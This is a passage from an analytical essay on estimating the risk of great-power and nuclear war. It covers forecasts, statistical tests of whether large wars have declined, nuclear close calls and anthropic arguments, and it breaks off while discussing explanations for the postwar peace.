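durable peace: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257.

After the quiet years, the constant-risk hypothesis therefore has a probability of 0.137/(0.137 + 0.257), or about 35 percent, and the durable-peace hypothesis has 65 percent, almost exactly the reverse of their starting probabilities.

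Clare forecast the next 77 years by averaging the two hypotheses, with a weight of 35 percent on constant risk and 65 percent on durable peace. The chance of at least one war by the end of the century is 79 percent under constant risk and 27 percent under durable peace, so the weighted average is about 45 percent.

That result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Clare showed that the forecast rises to 55 percent if the constant-risk hypothesis starts with a probability of 80 percent, and falls to 35 percent if it starts with 40 percent. He initially leaned towards constant risk because states still compete without a world government above them. He tried to judge the arguments as if he did not know about the 77 years of peace, but conceded that this was hard. Scholars came up with many of the explanations for a durable peace because they already knew there had been one.

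Clare's forecast is a weighted average of two risks, 27 percent if there is a durable peace and 79 percent if there isn't, so changing the starting probabilities can't move it outside that range. The 27 percent figure is based on Clare's assumption that a durable peace reduces the risk by 80 percent, a reduction he had no direct measurement of. If the reduction were 95 percent, his original starting probabilities would give a forecast of about 29 percent instead of 45. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who reviewed Clare's estimate, put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5 percent, which is below the minimum his model could produce with the 80 percent assumption.

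Counting the Korean War changes the result more than using either of the alternative starting points Clare tried. He describes Korea as the last war in which soldiers of competing great powers fought each other, but his calculation includes no great-power war after 1945. With one war in those 77 years, the probability that the risk is constant would rise from 65 percent to 73 percent instead of falling to 35 percent, and the forecast would be about 65 percent.

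That correction still uses the rate of two wars a century, which is too low for a definition that includes Korea. Levy's list up to 1945 gives about 14 a century. If someone sure that the peace is durable cut that rate by 80 percent, it would still be 2.8 percent a year, and the chance of a great-power war within 77 years would be almost 90 percent. Clare's 45 percent is best read as a forecast of an exceptionally large war, a category that leaves out Korea.

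His calculation implies a chance of about 22 percent by 2050, but in the 80,000 Hours profile Clare puts the chance of a great-power war by then at about one in three. He cites the close calls of the Cold War, current disputes, and the possibility that advanced AI will upset the balance of power, so judgement accounts for much of the difference.

### What forecasters expect

Crowd forecasts can take such current events into account, but they also depend on definitions. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, defined great powers as the ten countries that spend most on their militaries. In March 2023, the median forecast was 2048. The question later closed with an answer of 21 April 2024, although no war had just broken out between established great powers, probably because the spending ranking had changed. That month, SIPRI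 (2024), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, reported that Ukraine had become the eighth-largest spender in 2023, while Russia was third. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began in 2022, had apparently come to meet the question's definition of a great-power war because Ukraine was spending so much on its defence.

A replacement question defines great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. The median forecast is April 2045, with a 50% chance that the date falls between July 2035 and December 2069. Only 19 people had contributed to that forecast.

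Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* has far more forecasters, about 3,300. Their forecast is 22 percent, little changed from 20 percent in March 2023. The criteria, reproduced in Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?*, require that the countries involved have at least 30 percent of the world's GDP or half its population, and that at least 10 million people die. A war between the United States and China that killed five million would not count. The criteria also do not require great powers to be on opposite sides.

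Forecasts for particular pairs are easier to interpret. Clare cites aggregated forecasts from June 2023 that gave a 17 percent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, and 19 percent for China and India. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one of these wars would be 33 percent, so counting India as a great power makes a large difference. The forecast that the United States and Russia would fight a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths before 2050 was 20 percent. By November 2025, the forecast for *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021) had fallen to 13.5 percent.

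The Metaculus forecast for *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* is 10 percent. Only 36 people contributed to it, and it is hard to compare with the forecast for 2050 because its deadline depends on when AGI arrives.

Surveyed experts sound much more pessimistic. In late 2024, the Atlantic Council asked strategists and foresight specialists for *Welcome to 2035* (2025) whether they expected another world war by 2035, defined as a "multifront conflict among great powers". Forty percent said yes. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Welcome to 2036*, from a survey of 447 people in November and December 2025. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 41.2 percent said yes and 58.8 percent said no. Of those who said yes, 43 percent thought the war would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or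 South China Sea.

The 41 percent is the share of experts who answered yes to a yes-or-no question, which can be very different from the average probability they would give for a world war. If every respondent thought the chance was 30 percent, for example, they might all have said no. The definition also sets no minimum number of deaths, so some of those who said yes may have been thinking of a much smaller war than the one Metaculus describes.

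## Statistical tests of whether large wars have become rarer

Because great-power wars are rare, many researchers study all wars between states, and sometimes civil wars, to test whether wars since the Second World War differ from earlier ones. Their answers conflict, partly because the largest wars are so infrequent that a long period without one can easily happen by chance.

### Richardson's two patterns

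The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on "deadly quarrels", from murders to world wars, and found two patterns in the wars between 1820 and 1945.

The first was that wars began at random, at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. In such a process, the time since the last war does not help predict when the next one will begin.

The second was that the sizes of wars followed a power law. The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to 1/xᵅ, where α is a constant greater than 1. In modern data α is about 1.53, so wars that kill at least 100,000 people are only about 3.4 times as rare as wars that kill at least 10,000. The ratio is the same between one million and ten million deaths. The distribution is therefore heavy-tailed, and a few enormous wars account for much of the total of all war deaths.

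In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates this tail by imagining a United States where heights, unlike real ones, follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who passed these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

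*On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) shows that, with such a tail, a long run without a giant war is only weak evidence that the risk is low. In one dataset, two of the 362 wars up to 1945, or about 0.6 percent, were at least as large as the First World War. If each new war has the same chance of growing that large, there is a 30 percent chance that none of the next 200 will. If the chance were only one in 10,000 per war, that probability would be about 98 percent. Such a run is therefore only about three times as likely when the risk per war is that much lower.

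Richardson's model is stationary, meaning its probabilities do not change over time. He thought the ups and downs in his data "might be merely random", though he also saw a hint that humanity had become less warlike since 1829.

### Clauset's test

Clauset analyzed the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and the timing was consistent with a constant rate. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53.

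Clauset then asked whether the decades after 1939 were unusually quiet. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, as about a quarter of the wars did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a lull, he repeatedly simulated the history, keeping the starting dates of the 95 wars but giving each war a size picked at random from the historical sizes. He estimated a 62 percent chance that a simulated history would contain a spell of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The chance of a burst as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939 was about 11 percent.

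The 62 percent figure includes quiet spells that fall anywhere in the simulated history. The chance is much lower for the 64 years that began in 1940. If large wars arrive at random at the average rate for the whole period, those years would be expected to have about 8.5, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15 percent. At the rate before 1940, the expected number is about ten, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5 percent. Clauset's broader test suits someone who noticed the quiet first and then looked for a cause, while the narrower test is fairer to someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons.

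Clauset also estimated how long the lull would have to last to become statistically significant, meaning that an unchanged process would produce such a quiet period less than 5 percent of the time. If large wars keep starting every 12.8 years on average, that will take about a century from 2003. Even if no large wars start, it would take only a few decades less.

If the risk is unchanged, Clauset's model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. That estimate depends heavily on the Second World War itself, which is one of 95 wars in the data. A century brings about 52 new wars, so if each has a 1 in 95 chance of being as large, the chance of at least one is 1 − (94/95)⁵², or about 42 percent. A calculation from the power law fitted to the 51 largest wars gives about 37 percent. Moving the exponent up or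 down by 0.07, the uncertainty Clauset reports, gives a range of 23 to 55 percent.

Clauset thinks a dramatic shift is unlikely, but accepts that there is substantial evidence for forces that reduce war. He is puzzled that the number and sizes of wars could stay so steady while population, trade, weapons and the number of states changed so much. One possible explanation is that peace among the mostly European powers coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

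### Pinker's case and the objections to it

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that a person's chance of dying violently had fallen greatly over the centuries. As the Mershon Center's *An End to War?* summarizes his explanation, the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism have favoured empathy, self-control and reason over predation and revenge. His argument about war in particular relies on the long peace and the further drop in fighting after the Cold War.

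Pinker found that organized violence in Europe had risen and fallen several times since 1400. He also knew about Richardson's power law, and wrote that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". His critics agree with him about that, and about the fall in battle deaths since 1945, but they deny that the fall shows a lower underlying risk.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The distribution of casualties had such a heavy tail that the average size of a war appeared to be infinite. Since no war can kill more people than are alive, they built that limit into their model. They estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the average of the wars on record, because the worst war that could happen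 has not happened yet. For the last 500 years, where the data are better, they found no trend in how often large wars occur. Cirillo (2020), in *Forecasting*, wrote that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

That conclusion is too strong. Spagat and van Weezel point out that Cirillo and Taleb fitted one model to two thousand years of data without testing for a change at any particular date. Suppose a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads for 500 flips and a 30 percent chance for the next 65. Over all 565 flips, the expected number of heads is about 270 instead of 282, a difference that looks like chance. The last 65 flips alone would probably reveal the change, with about 20 heads instead of 32. Cirillo and Taleb also refused to let other researchers examine their data, so nobody else could run that test.

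Braumoeller's objections, in *Only the Dead*, are easier to check because he used the Correlates of War data. According to the Mershon Center, he estimated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has a 2 percent chance of becoming as devastating for its combatants as the First World War. At fifty wars a century, that gives a 64 percent chance of at least one such war. He put the chance of a war that kills more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle at 13 percent per century. In his view, giant wars usually grow out of ordinary ones, because leaders who do not want to lose take steps that each seem reasonable at the time.

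### Evidence of a change

Other statisticians have found signs of a change in the same 95 wars by searching for the year that best separates larger wars from smaller ones, rather than testing a year chosen in advance. Nils Lid Hjort, writing for the University of Oslo in 2018, applied this method to Clauset's 51 larger wars. The best dividing date was February 1965, listed in the data as the start of the second phase of the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.45 for the 37 wars before that date and 1.93 for the 14 from then on.

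With an exponent of 1.45, about one in 33 of these larger wars would reach the size of the Second World War, compared with about one in 1,300 with an exponent of 1.93. If larger wars keep starting at their long-run rate, the higher exponent lowers the chance of another war on that scale from 57 percent per century to about 2 percent. Fourteen wars are far too few to establish the higher exponent, but a change that is barely detectable in the data can greatly alter the estimated risk.

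Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 0.7 percent of the time if nothing had changed. However, that calculation treats 1965 as chosen in advance, and searching for the date with the sharpest contrast makes a low p-value more likely even when the risk is constant. He also ran two checks that did not fix a date, and these gave weaker evidence. One was not significant, and the other gave a p-value of 0.06.

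Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all 95 wars instead of only the larger ones, and found 1950 to be the most likely year of change. The method assumes a single abrupt change and will produce a date even if there was none, as Cunen had explained in her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018). The team therefore also measured how much war sizes had changed. The number of deaths that separates the largest quarter of wars from the rest was significantly lower after 1950, although the year of the change remained very uncertain.

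Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that allows any number of changes. They first tested it on artificial power-law data to make sure that it could find real changes. In the historical data, they also found a change around 1950, along with others in the 1830s, around 1910 and around 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950 mark off the era of the world wars. This is good evidence that the era was exceptional, but it leaves open whether the years since 1950 have been more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

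*After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, 2023) revisits that comparison with a different dataset. It argues that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful, because before 1920 the list includes only states that Britain and France recognized. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The paper instead uses Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the combatants were recognized states.

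On this list, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. If that rate had continued, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but 49 did. The chance of so few at the earlier rate is less than one in 10,000. For wars with more than 4,178 deaths, the middle of the range, the earlier rate predicts about 40, but there were 28. The chance of so few is about 3 percent. This is strong evidence that conventional wars have become less frequent.

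The evidence of a decline disappears for the largest wars. The data contain ten wars with more than 100,000 battlefield deaths in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the next 61 years, close to the 4.04 expected if the rate had not changed. Only a comparison with the first half of the twentieth century, which had seven of the ten earlier wars, suggests a fall.

### Why the tests disagree

Spagat and van Weezel changed Clauset's choices one at a time to see which mattered. The most important was whether to use raw death counts or divide them by world population. With raw counts, they found no decline that came close to significance. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, reached the same conclusion with a different method.

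World population was about 1.26 billion in 1850 and 6.07 billion in 2000, so a war that killed 100,000 people in 1850 killed the same share of the world's population as one that killed 480,000 in 2000. Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by population nearly always produces an apparent decline. He adds that it makes sense as a model of war only if each additional person adds equally to the violence, in which case doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Cirillo and Taleb quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with "only a relative decrease".

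Spagat and colleagues reply that nobody objects to murder rates, which also adjust for population. India has far more murders than El Salvador, but its murder rate in 2018 was less than a sixteenth as high. Both sides are right, because deaths per head measure the danger to an average person, while absolute deaths better indicate whether the world still produces wars as large as it used to. Per-head figures therefore cannot settle whether another war on the scale of the Second World War has become less likely.

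The choice of break year matters almost as much. The power-law exponents for interstate wars before and after 1945 are nearly identical, at 1.54 and 1.55. Spagat and van Weezel used deaths per head and included civil wars, and still found no significant change at 1945. When they moved the break to 1950, many of their tests became significant, some at the 1 percent level. The move shifted two of the deadliest wars on record, the last phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, from the later period to the earlier one. Spagat and colleagues defend 1950 by arguing that the superpowers learned from the Korean War how to manage their rivalry. But 1950 had also stood out in earlier analyses of much the same wars, so a significant result at that year is not fully independent of those analyses.

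Adding civil wars makes change easier to detect, because there are about three times as many of them as interstate wars. Clauset leaves them out because they have different causes and are less often very large. Spagat and van Weezel include them because they see no good theoretical reason to separate the two kinds of war, and because some of the worst violence since 1945 has been within states. However, Spagat and colleagues note that the Correlates of War death counts for civil wars often include deaths outside battle, while those for interstate wars usually do not, which makes the two harder to compare.

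Battle deaths are an imperfect measure even for interstate wars. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that better military medicine turns deaths into injuries, so the same amount of fighting now causes fewer recorded battle deaths. Spagat and colleagues answer that saving the wounded is a real part of the decline. They add that the data leave out soldiers who died of disease, which used to kill more American troops than the enemy did. Counting those deaths would make earlier wars look deadlier.

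All of these tests have limited statistical power, the probability of detecting a real change. If the rate of large wars had halved after 1939, from Clauset's figure of one every 6.2 years, the expected number over 64 years would fall from about 10.4 to 5.2. A simple test at the 5 percent level would detect the change only if there were four or fewer large wars. That would happen about 41 percent of the time, so the test would miss a real halving more often than not. Spagat and van Weezel add that Clauset's data would not rule out the possibility that wars with more than five million battle deaths have become almost impossible, since no war after 1945 has come close to that size.

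Clauset's result is therefore weak evidence that the risk of very large wars has stayed the same, but better evidence that the relative peace since 1945 does not prove the risk has fallen.

### Ukraine and the great powers

Clauset's data end in 2003 and the Project Mars data in 2011, so neither covers Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Spagat and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that its battle deaths almost certainly put it in the top quarter of conventional wars since 1800, but that one war could not reverse the patterns they had found. The war has also passed Clauset's threshold for a large war. At the postwar rate of one every 12.8 years, there should have been about 1.8 large interstate wars between 2004 and 2026. If Ukraine's is the only one, the quieter postwar pattern has continued. At the average rate since 1823, there should have been about three, and the chance of one or none is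 about 20 percent, so the count since 2003 hardly helps to decide between the two rates.

None of these studies tests great-power war directly. The largest interstate wars since 1945 include the Korean, Vietnam and Iran-Iraq wars, and only the Korean War might count as a war between great powers. Great-power wars make up roughly a tenth of the interstate wars in the Correlates of War data. If they had stopped after 1953, the overall rate of war would have fallen by about 10 percent, a drop that Spagat and colleagues say their method would probably miss. The sizes of wars would change more, since both world wars were between great powers, but the tests are weakest for wars of that size. The slowdown in conventional wars since 1950 could also be largely due to the end of colonial conquest, in which case it would be weak evidence that war between the United States, Russia and China has become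 less likely.

The assumption of a constant rate also works less well for particular pairs of states than for the world as a whole. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, studied 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts involving the same two states from 1816 to 2014. Gaps of about eight months to 55 years followed a power law, so a new conflict is most likely soon after the last one and becomes less likely as the quiet continues. This is mildly reassuring for a pair of great powers that have not clashed in decades. But the data include threats and minor clashes as well as wars, and rivals can avoid these lesser conflicts for years without becoming any less likely to fight a major war.

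## What close calls reveal about the risk of nuclear war

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so anyone estimating the risk of one needs other evidence. The obvious evidence is the false alarms, accidents and crises since 1945 that might have led to nuclear war, but people draw opposite conclusions from them.

Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, takes the large number of close calls as a sign that the risk is irrationally high. He writes that a global nuclear war might already have happened without people such as Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Some of the experts and forecasters surveyed by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, took the opposite view, that the incidents show a system recovering from its errors. Those who thought the risk low pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear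 weapon in war since 1945, and that better safety mechanisms had made accidental and inadvertent use less likely.

### The arithmetic of repeated escapes

Suppose there were N incidents, and each had the same probability q of ending in nuclear war, whatever happened in the others. The chance of surviving them all is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is 1 percent, the chance of surviving ten incidents is 90 percent. If q is 20 percent, the chance is 11 percent, slightly less than that of getting three heads in a row. By the usual 5 percent standard, ten escapes rule out only values of q above about 26 percent. A hundred escapes would rule out values above about 3 percent.

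Surviving ten close calls makes the lower figure more likely. Someone who at first thought risks of 1 percent and 20 percent per incident equally likely should now give the 20 percent figure a probability of 0.11/(0.11 + 0.90), or about 11 percent. A long list of close calls is therefore a poor argument that each one was very dangerous, because if each had been, the chance of surviving them all would shrink as the list grew. A participant in the online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes someone who would have put the danger at about 25 percent in many of these incidents, until she noticed how the risks add up and took that as a reason to doubt her estimates. At that rate, the chance of surviving ten incidents is less than 6 percent.

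The annual risk also depends on how often incidents happen. One incident a year with a 1 percent chance of war is about as dangerous as one every twenty years with a 20 percent chance, so a long list of incidents can still mean a serious risk even if each one was fairly unlikely to lead to war.

The formula assumes that the incidents were independent, but they were not. Several of the best known happened within a few days in October 1962. If Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid war, their determination made all of those incidents less dangerous. Likewise, none of the four bombs in the Thule crash of 1968 produced a nuclear explosion, but this is closer to one test of their safety than to four because they were all in the same crash.

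Dependence between incidents can change the result a great deal. Suppose all ten happen in the same period, which is equally likely to be tense, when each incident has a 40 percent chance of causing war, or calm, when none could. The average q is still 20 percent, but the chance of surviving all ten is about 50 percent instead of 11. After ten escapes, the period would almost certainly have been calm, so the escapes would not show how dangerous a false alarm is in a tense one.

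Nobody knows the number of close calls, N, either. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that the story of the submarine B-59's nuclear torpedo became public only in 2002, and presumes that other close calls are still secret. If there were another hundred incidents, each with a 1 percent chance of war, the chance of surviving them all would fall from 90 percent to 33 percent.

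Publicity distorts the list in the other direction. A false alarm that an officer dismissed within a minute is unlikely to become famous, so the well-known incidents were probably more dangerous than the typical one. Retelling can also make them look worse than they were. Scouras, for example, repeats the poorly supported claim that three officers on B-59 had to agree to a launch.

### Telling luck from good safeguards

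We can learn more about the risk of nuclear war from what stopped each close call, and what would have stopped it if that had failed, than from the number of close calls. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 would still have had to get past the radar operators and his superiors, which looks partly like a working safeguard. The pilots in Wisconsin in 1962 stopped because an officer drove out to the runway in time, which looks more like luck.

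Knowing how far incidents usually got would also help. In an invented example, a false alarm has to pass four checks before it causes a war, and each check stops 90 percent of the alarms that reach it. Of 10,000 alarms, about 1,000 would pass the first check, 100 the second, ten the third and one the fourth. A record with this pattern would be good evidence that the checks work, and would allow an estimate of the remaining risk before any war had happened. If most serious alarms instead reached the last check and were each stopped by one person's hunch, the absence of war would look much more like luck.

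To do this, researchers would need complete records of alarms from both sides, including routine ones. They would also need to know whether the same faults recurred after repairs, since Sagan found that the organizations in charge resisted learning from their mistakes. Somewhat reassuringly, no known false alarm has led a national leader to order a nuclear attack, and no known accident has caused a nuclear explosion. If incidents had often come within one step of war, some would probably have led to one of these outcomes.

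### Histories that nobody survives to study

Counting close calls may also be misleading because only survivors can count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that killed all observers. The historical record would therefore make such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

In their model, a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Among histories in which someone is left to look back, the share that contain the catastrophe is

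PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

The true probability P is larger than this share by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ)/Q.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption with a probability (P) of 0.5 and a 0.1 chance (Q) that humanity survives it. Only one surviving history in eleven contains the eruption, so its true probability is 5.5 times its frequency in survivors' records. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and they conclude that the record then deserves no confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had made a similar argument about cosmic disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if such disasters sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped.

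Both papers are mainly about natural disasters, and the correction is much smaller for a war that most people would survive. If humanity is certain to survive, Q is 1 and the correction disappears. A more cautious approach lets Q stand for one person's chance of surviving. If P is 0.5 and a nuclear war kills half of all people, the factor is 1.5, and a third of the people looking back would still have a nuclear war in their past.

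The same adjustment, weighting each history by the number of people left alive in it, applies to the comparison between a q of 1 percent and a q of 20 percent. Without the adjustment, ten escapes reduce the probability that q is 20 percent from 50 to 11 percent. With it, they reduce that probability to 17 percent if a war would have killed half of all people. If a war would have killed 99 percent, they reduce it only to 48 percent, so surviving the incidents is almost no evidence of safety.

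The argument therefore depends on how deadly a nuclear war would be. Tegmark cites a climate simulation in which smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia cools many major farming regions by about 20°C for two summers. He argues that nobody can guarantee that most people would survive, though he acknowledges great uncertainty about how much smoke the war would produce and how high it would rise.

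Participants in *Nuclear war anthropics* object that peace and extinction are not the only possible outcomes. A close call could have destroyed a single city, or left most of the United States and the Soviet Union in ruins with many survivors elsewhere. People would remember these wars, so the fact that only survivors can look back at the record cannot explain why it contains none.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the correction even for catastrophes that kill everyone. He imagines a Martian, in no danger, who studies Earth's history. If life on Earth has lasted for a very large number of generations, the Martian should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth has the same evidence. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

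Thomas agrees that histories with survivors tend to contain unusually few catastrophes. But long survival is itself evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide if the record is long enough. His argument relies on a view about what people can infer from their own existence, and he expects that view to remain controversial. Even if he is right, nuclear history is short, so the record is consistent with a wide range of risks.

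### Estimates from incidents and fault trees

Some of the most quoted figures for the risk of nuclear war are guesses about a single crisis. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was one in three. It also lists a 2022 American intelligence estimate of a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Neither figure is an annual risk, and the second covers any use of nuclear weapons, which might not lead to a nuclear war.

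In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the electrical engineer Martin Hellman used an incident model to turn such guesses into an annual rate. He started from one crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in about fifty years, or 2 percent a year. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the three figures gives an annual risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. The calculation is easy to check, but the first figure comes from a single crisis and the other two are judgements. The model also leaves out wars that don't start from such a crisis.

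A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used one to study inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 10 percent chance of a serious false alarm, a 10 percent chance that it comes during a crisis, and a 5 percent chance that leaders then launch. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of 0.05 percent. If each of the three figures could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the annual risk could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 1.35 percent.

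Fault trees also give wrong estimates if they treat connected failures as independent. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the United States hurriedly redirected radars, which made false alarms more likely just when leaders had most reason to believe them. Scouras questions the validity of existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war because they are either intuitive or based on very simple analyses. He still thinks more structured methods could be useful for policy, even if they never produce a precise figure.

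### What experts and forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's most recent large survey, conducted between March and August 2024, Williams and colleagues questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10 percent.

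The table sets these results beside earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected. The annual figures assume a constant risk.

| Who answered | Event | Median forecast | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
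| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions, since a single bomb would count as a nuclear attack but would probably not kill 10 million people. But definitions do not explain why superforecasters in 2022 gave a higher annual risk of losing a tenth of humanity than superforecasters in 2024 gave for losing 10 million people, a disaster about one-eightieth the size. The groups were different and the gap is small, but the comparison suggests that people struggle to distinguish between very small probabilities.

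Estimates also varied widely around the medians. In 2024, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Williams and colleagues note that earlier forecasts of catastrophic events have sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

Most of the evidence for the superforecasters' good record comes from questions about the next one to six months, so that record does not settle who is right. The forecasts for 2045 may also depend on the mood when they were made. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecast made after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent, several times the annual risk that either group of superforecasters in the table expected. It rated an accident or a false alarm as the most likely route to escalation.

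Williams and colleagues also asked how people would change their forecasts if a nuclear weapon went off by 2030. If a state launched one because it wrongly believed it was under attack, the median expert and the median superforecaster would triple their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. Participants disagreed about what an accidental explosion would imply. The median expert and the median superforecaster would not change their estimates, but about 15 percent of participants would lower theirs, with some arguing that the shock would push governments to reduce the danger.

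The years without a nuclear war do not show which forecasts are right either. Over the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been about 83 percent at the experts' annual rate, 96 percent at the superforecasters' and 46 percent at 1 percent a year. Only much higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record. At 5 percent a year, for example, the chance would have been 2 percent.

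## Explanations for the postwar peace among great powers

Scholars have attributed the absence of another world war to nuclear weapons, a growing aversion to war, trade, democracy, international institutions and American power. Counting wars and close calls cannot show which explanation is right. More than one may be, since peace between France and Germany need not have the same cause as peace between the United States and the Soviet Union.

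### Nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could hope to gain from a major war. The best evidence that this mattered is that fear of escalation helped settle the Cuban missile crisis and kept American troops out of Ukraine.

The statistical evidence is weaker. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons but rise when only one does. When Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller tried to replicate the study, they found that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million, according to an article from the London School of Economics (2013). In their own analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

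That result does not show that deterrence fails. The nine nuclear-armed states form only 36 pairs, and many, such as Britain and France, have had no serious reason to fight since they acquired nuclear weapons. With so few cases, one small war can greatly change the estimate. Other reasonable statistical models do show a deterrent effect.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented all fighting between great powers. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, although the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not. Nuclear deterrence also cannot explain why great-power wars had been getting rarer for centuries before 1945.

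### A change in attitudes to war

The political scientist John Mueller thinks nuclear weapons were unnecessary for the postwar peace. Before 1914, serious writers in Europe and North America often praised war as noble and cleansing, but hardly any did after 1918. In *War is on the Rocks*, Mueller (2021) argues that the First World War discredited war between developed countries, much as earlier generations had come to reject slavery. By this account, nuclear weapons had nothing to deter during the Cold War. Researchers have so far found no serious plans in the Soviet archives for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

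The archives are good evidence that Moscow was not planning such an attack, but they do not show why. Deterrence may have been the reason, since a government that expects nuclear retaliation has little reason to plan an attack. Mueller replies that anyone who credits deterrence must first show that Soviet leaders ever wanted to risk another world war. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, when he thought the United States would probably stay out, so his caution seems to have depended partly on what he expected Washington to do.

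The Second World War is the obvious counterexample, since it began only two decades after attitudes to war supposedly changed. Mueller blames Hitler for the war in Europe and says that Japan had not learned the lesson of the First World War because it had barely taken part. But if one leader can start a world war despite the prevailing attitude, that attitude offers little protection.

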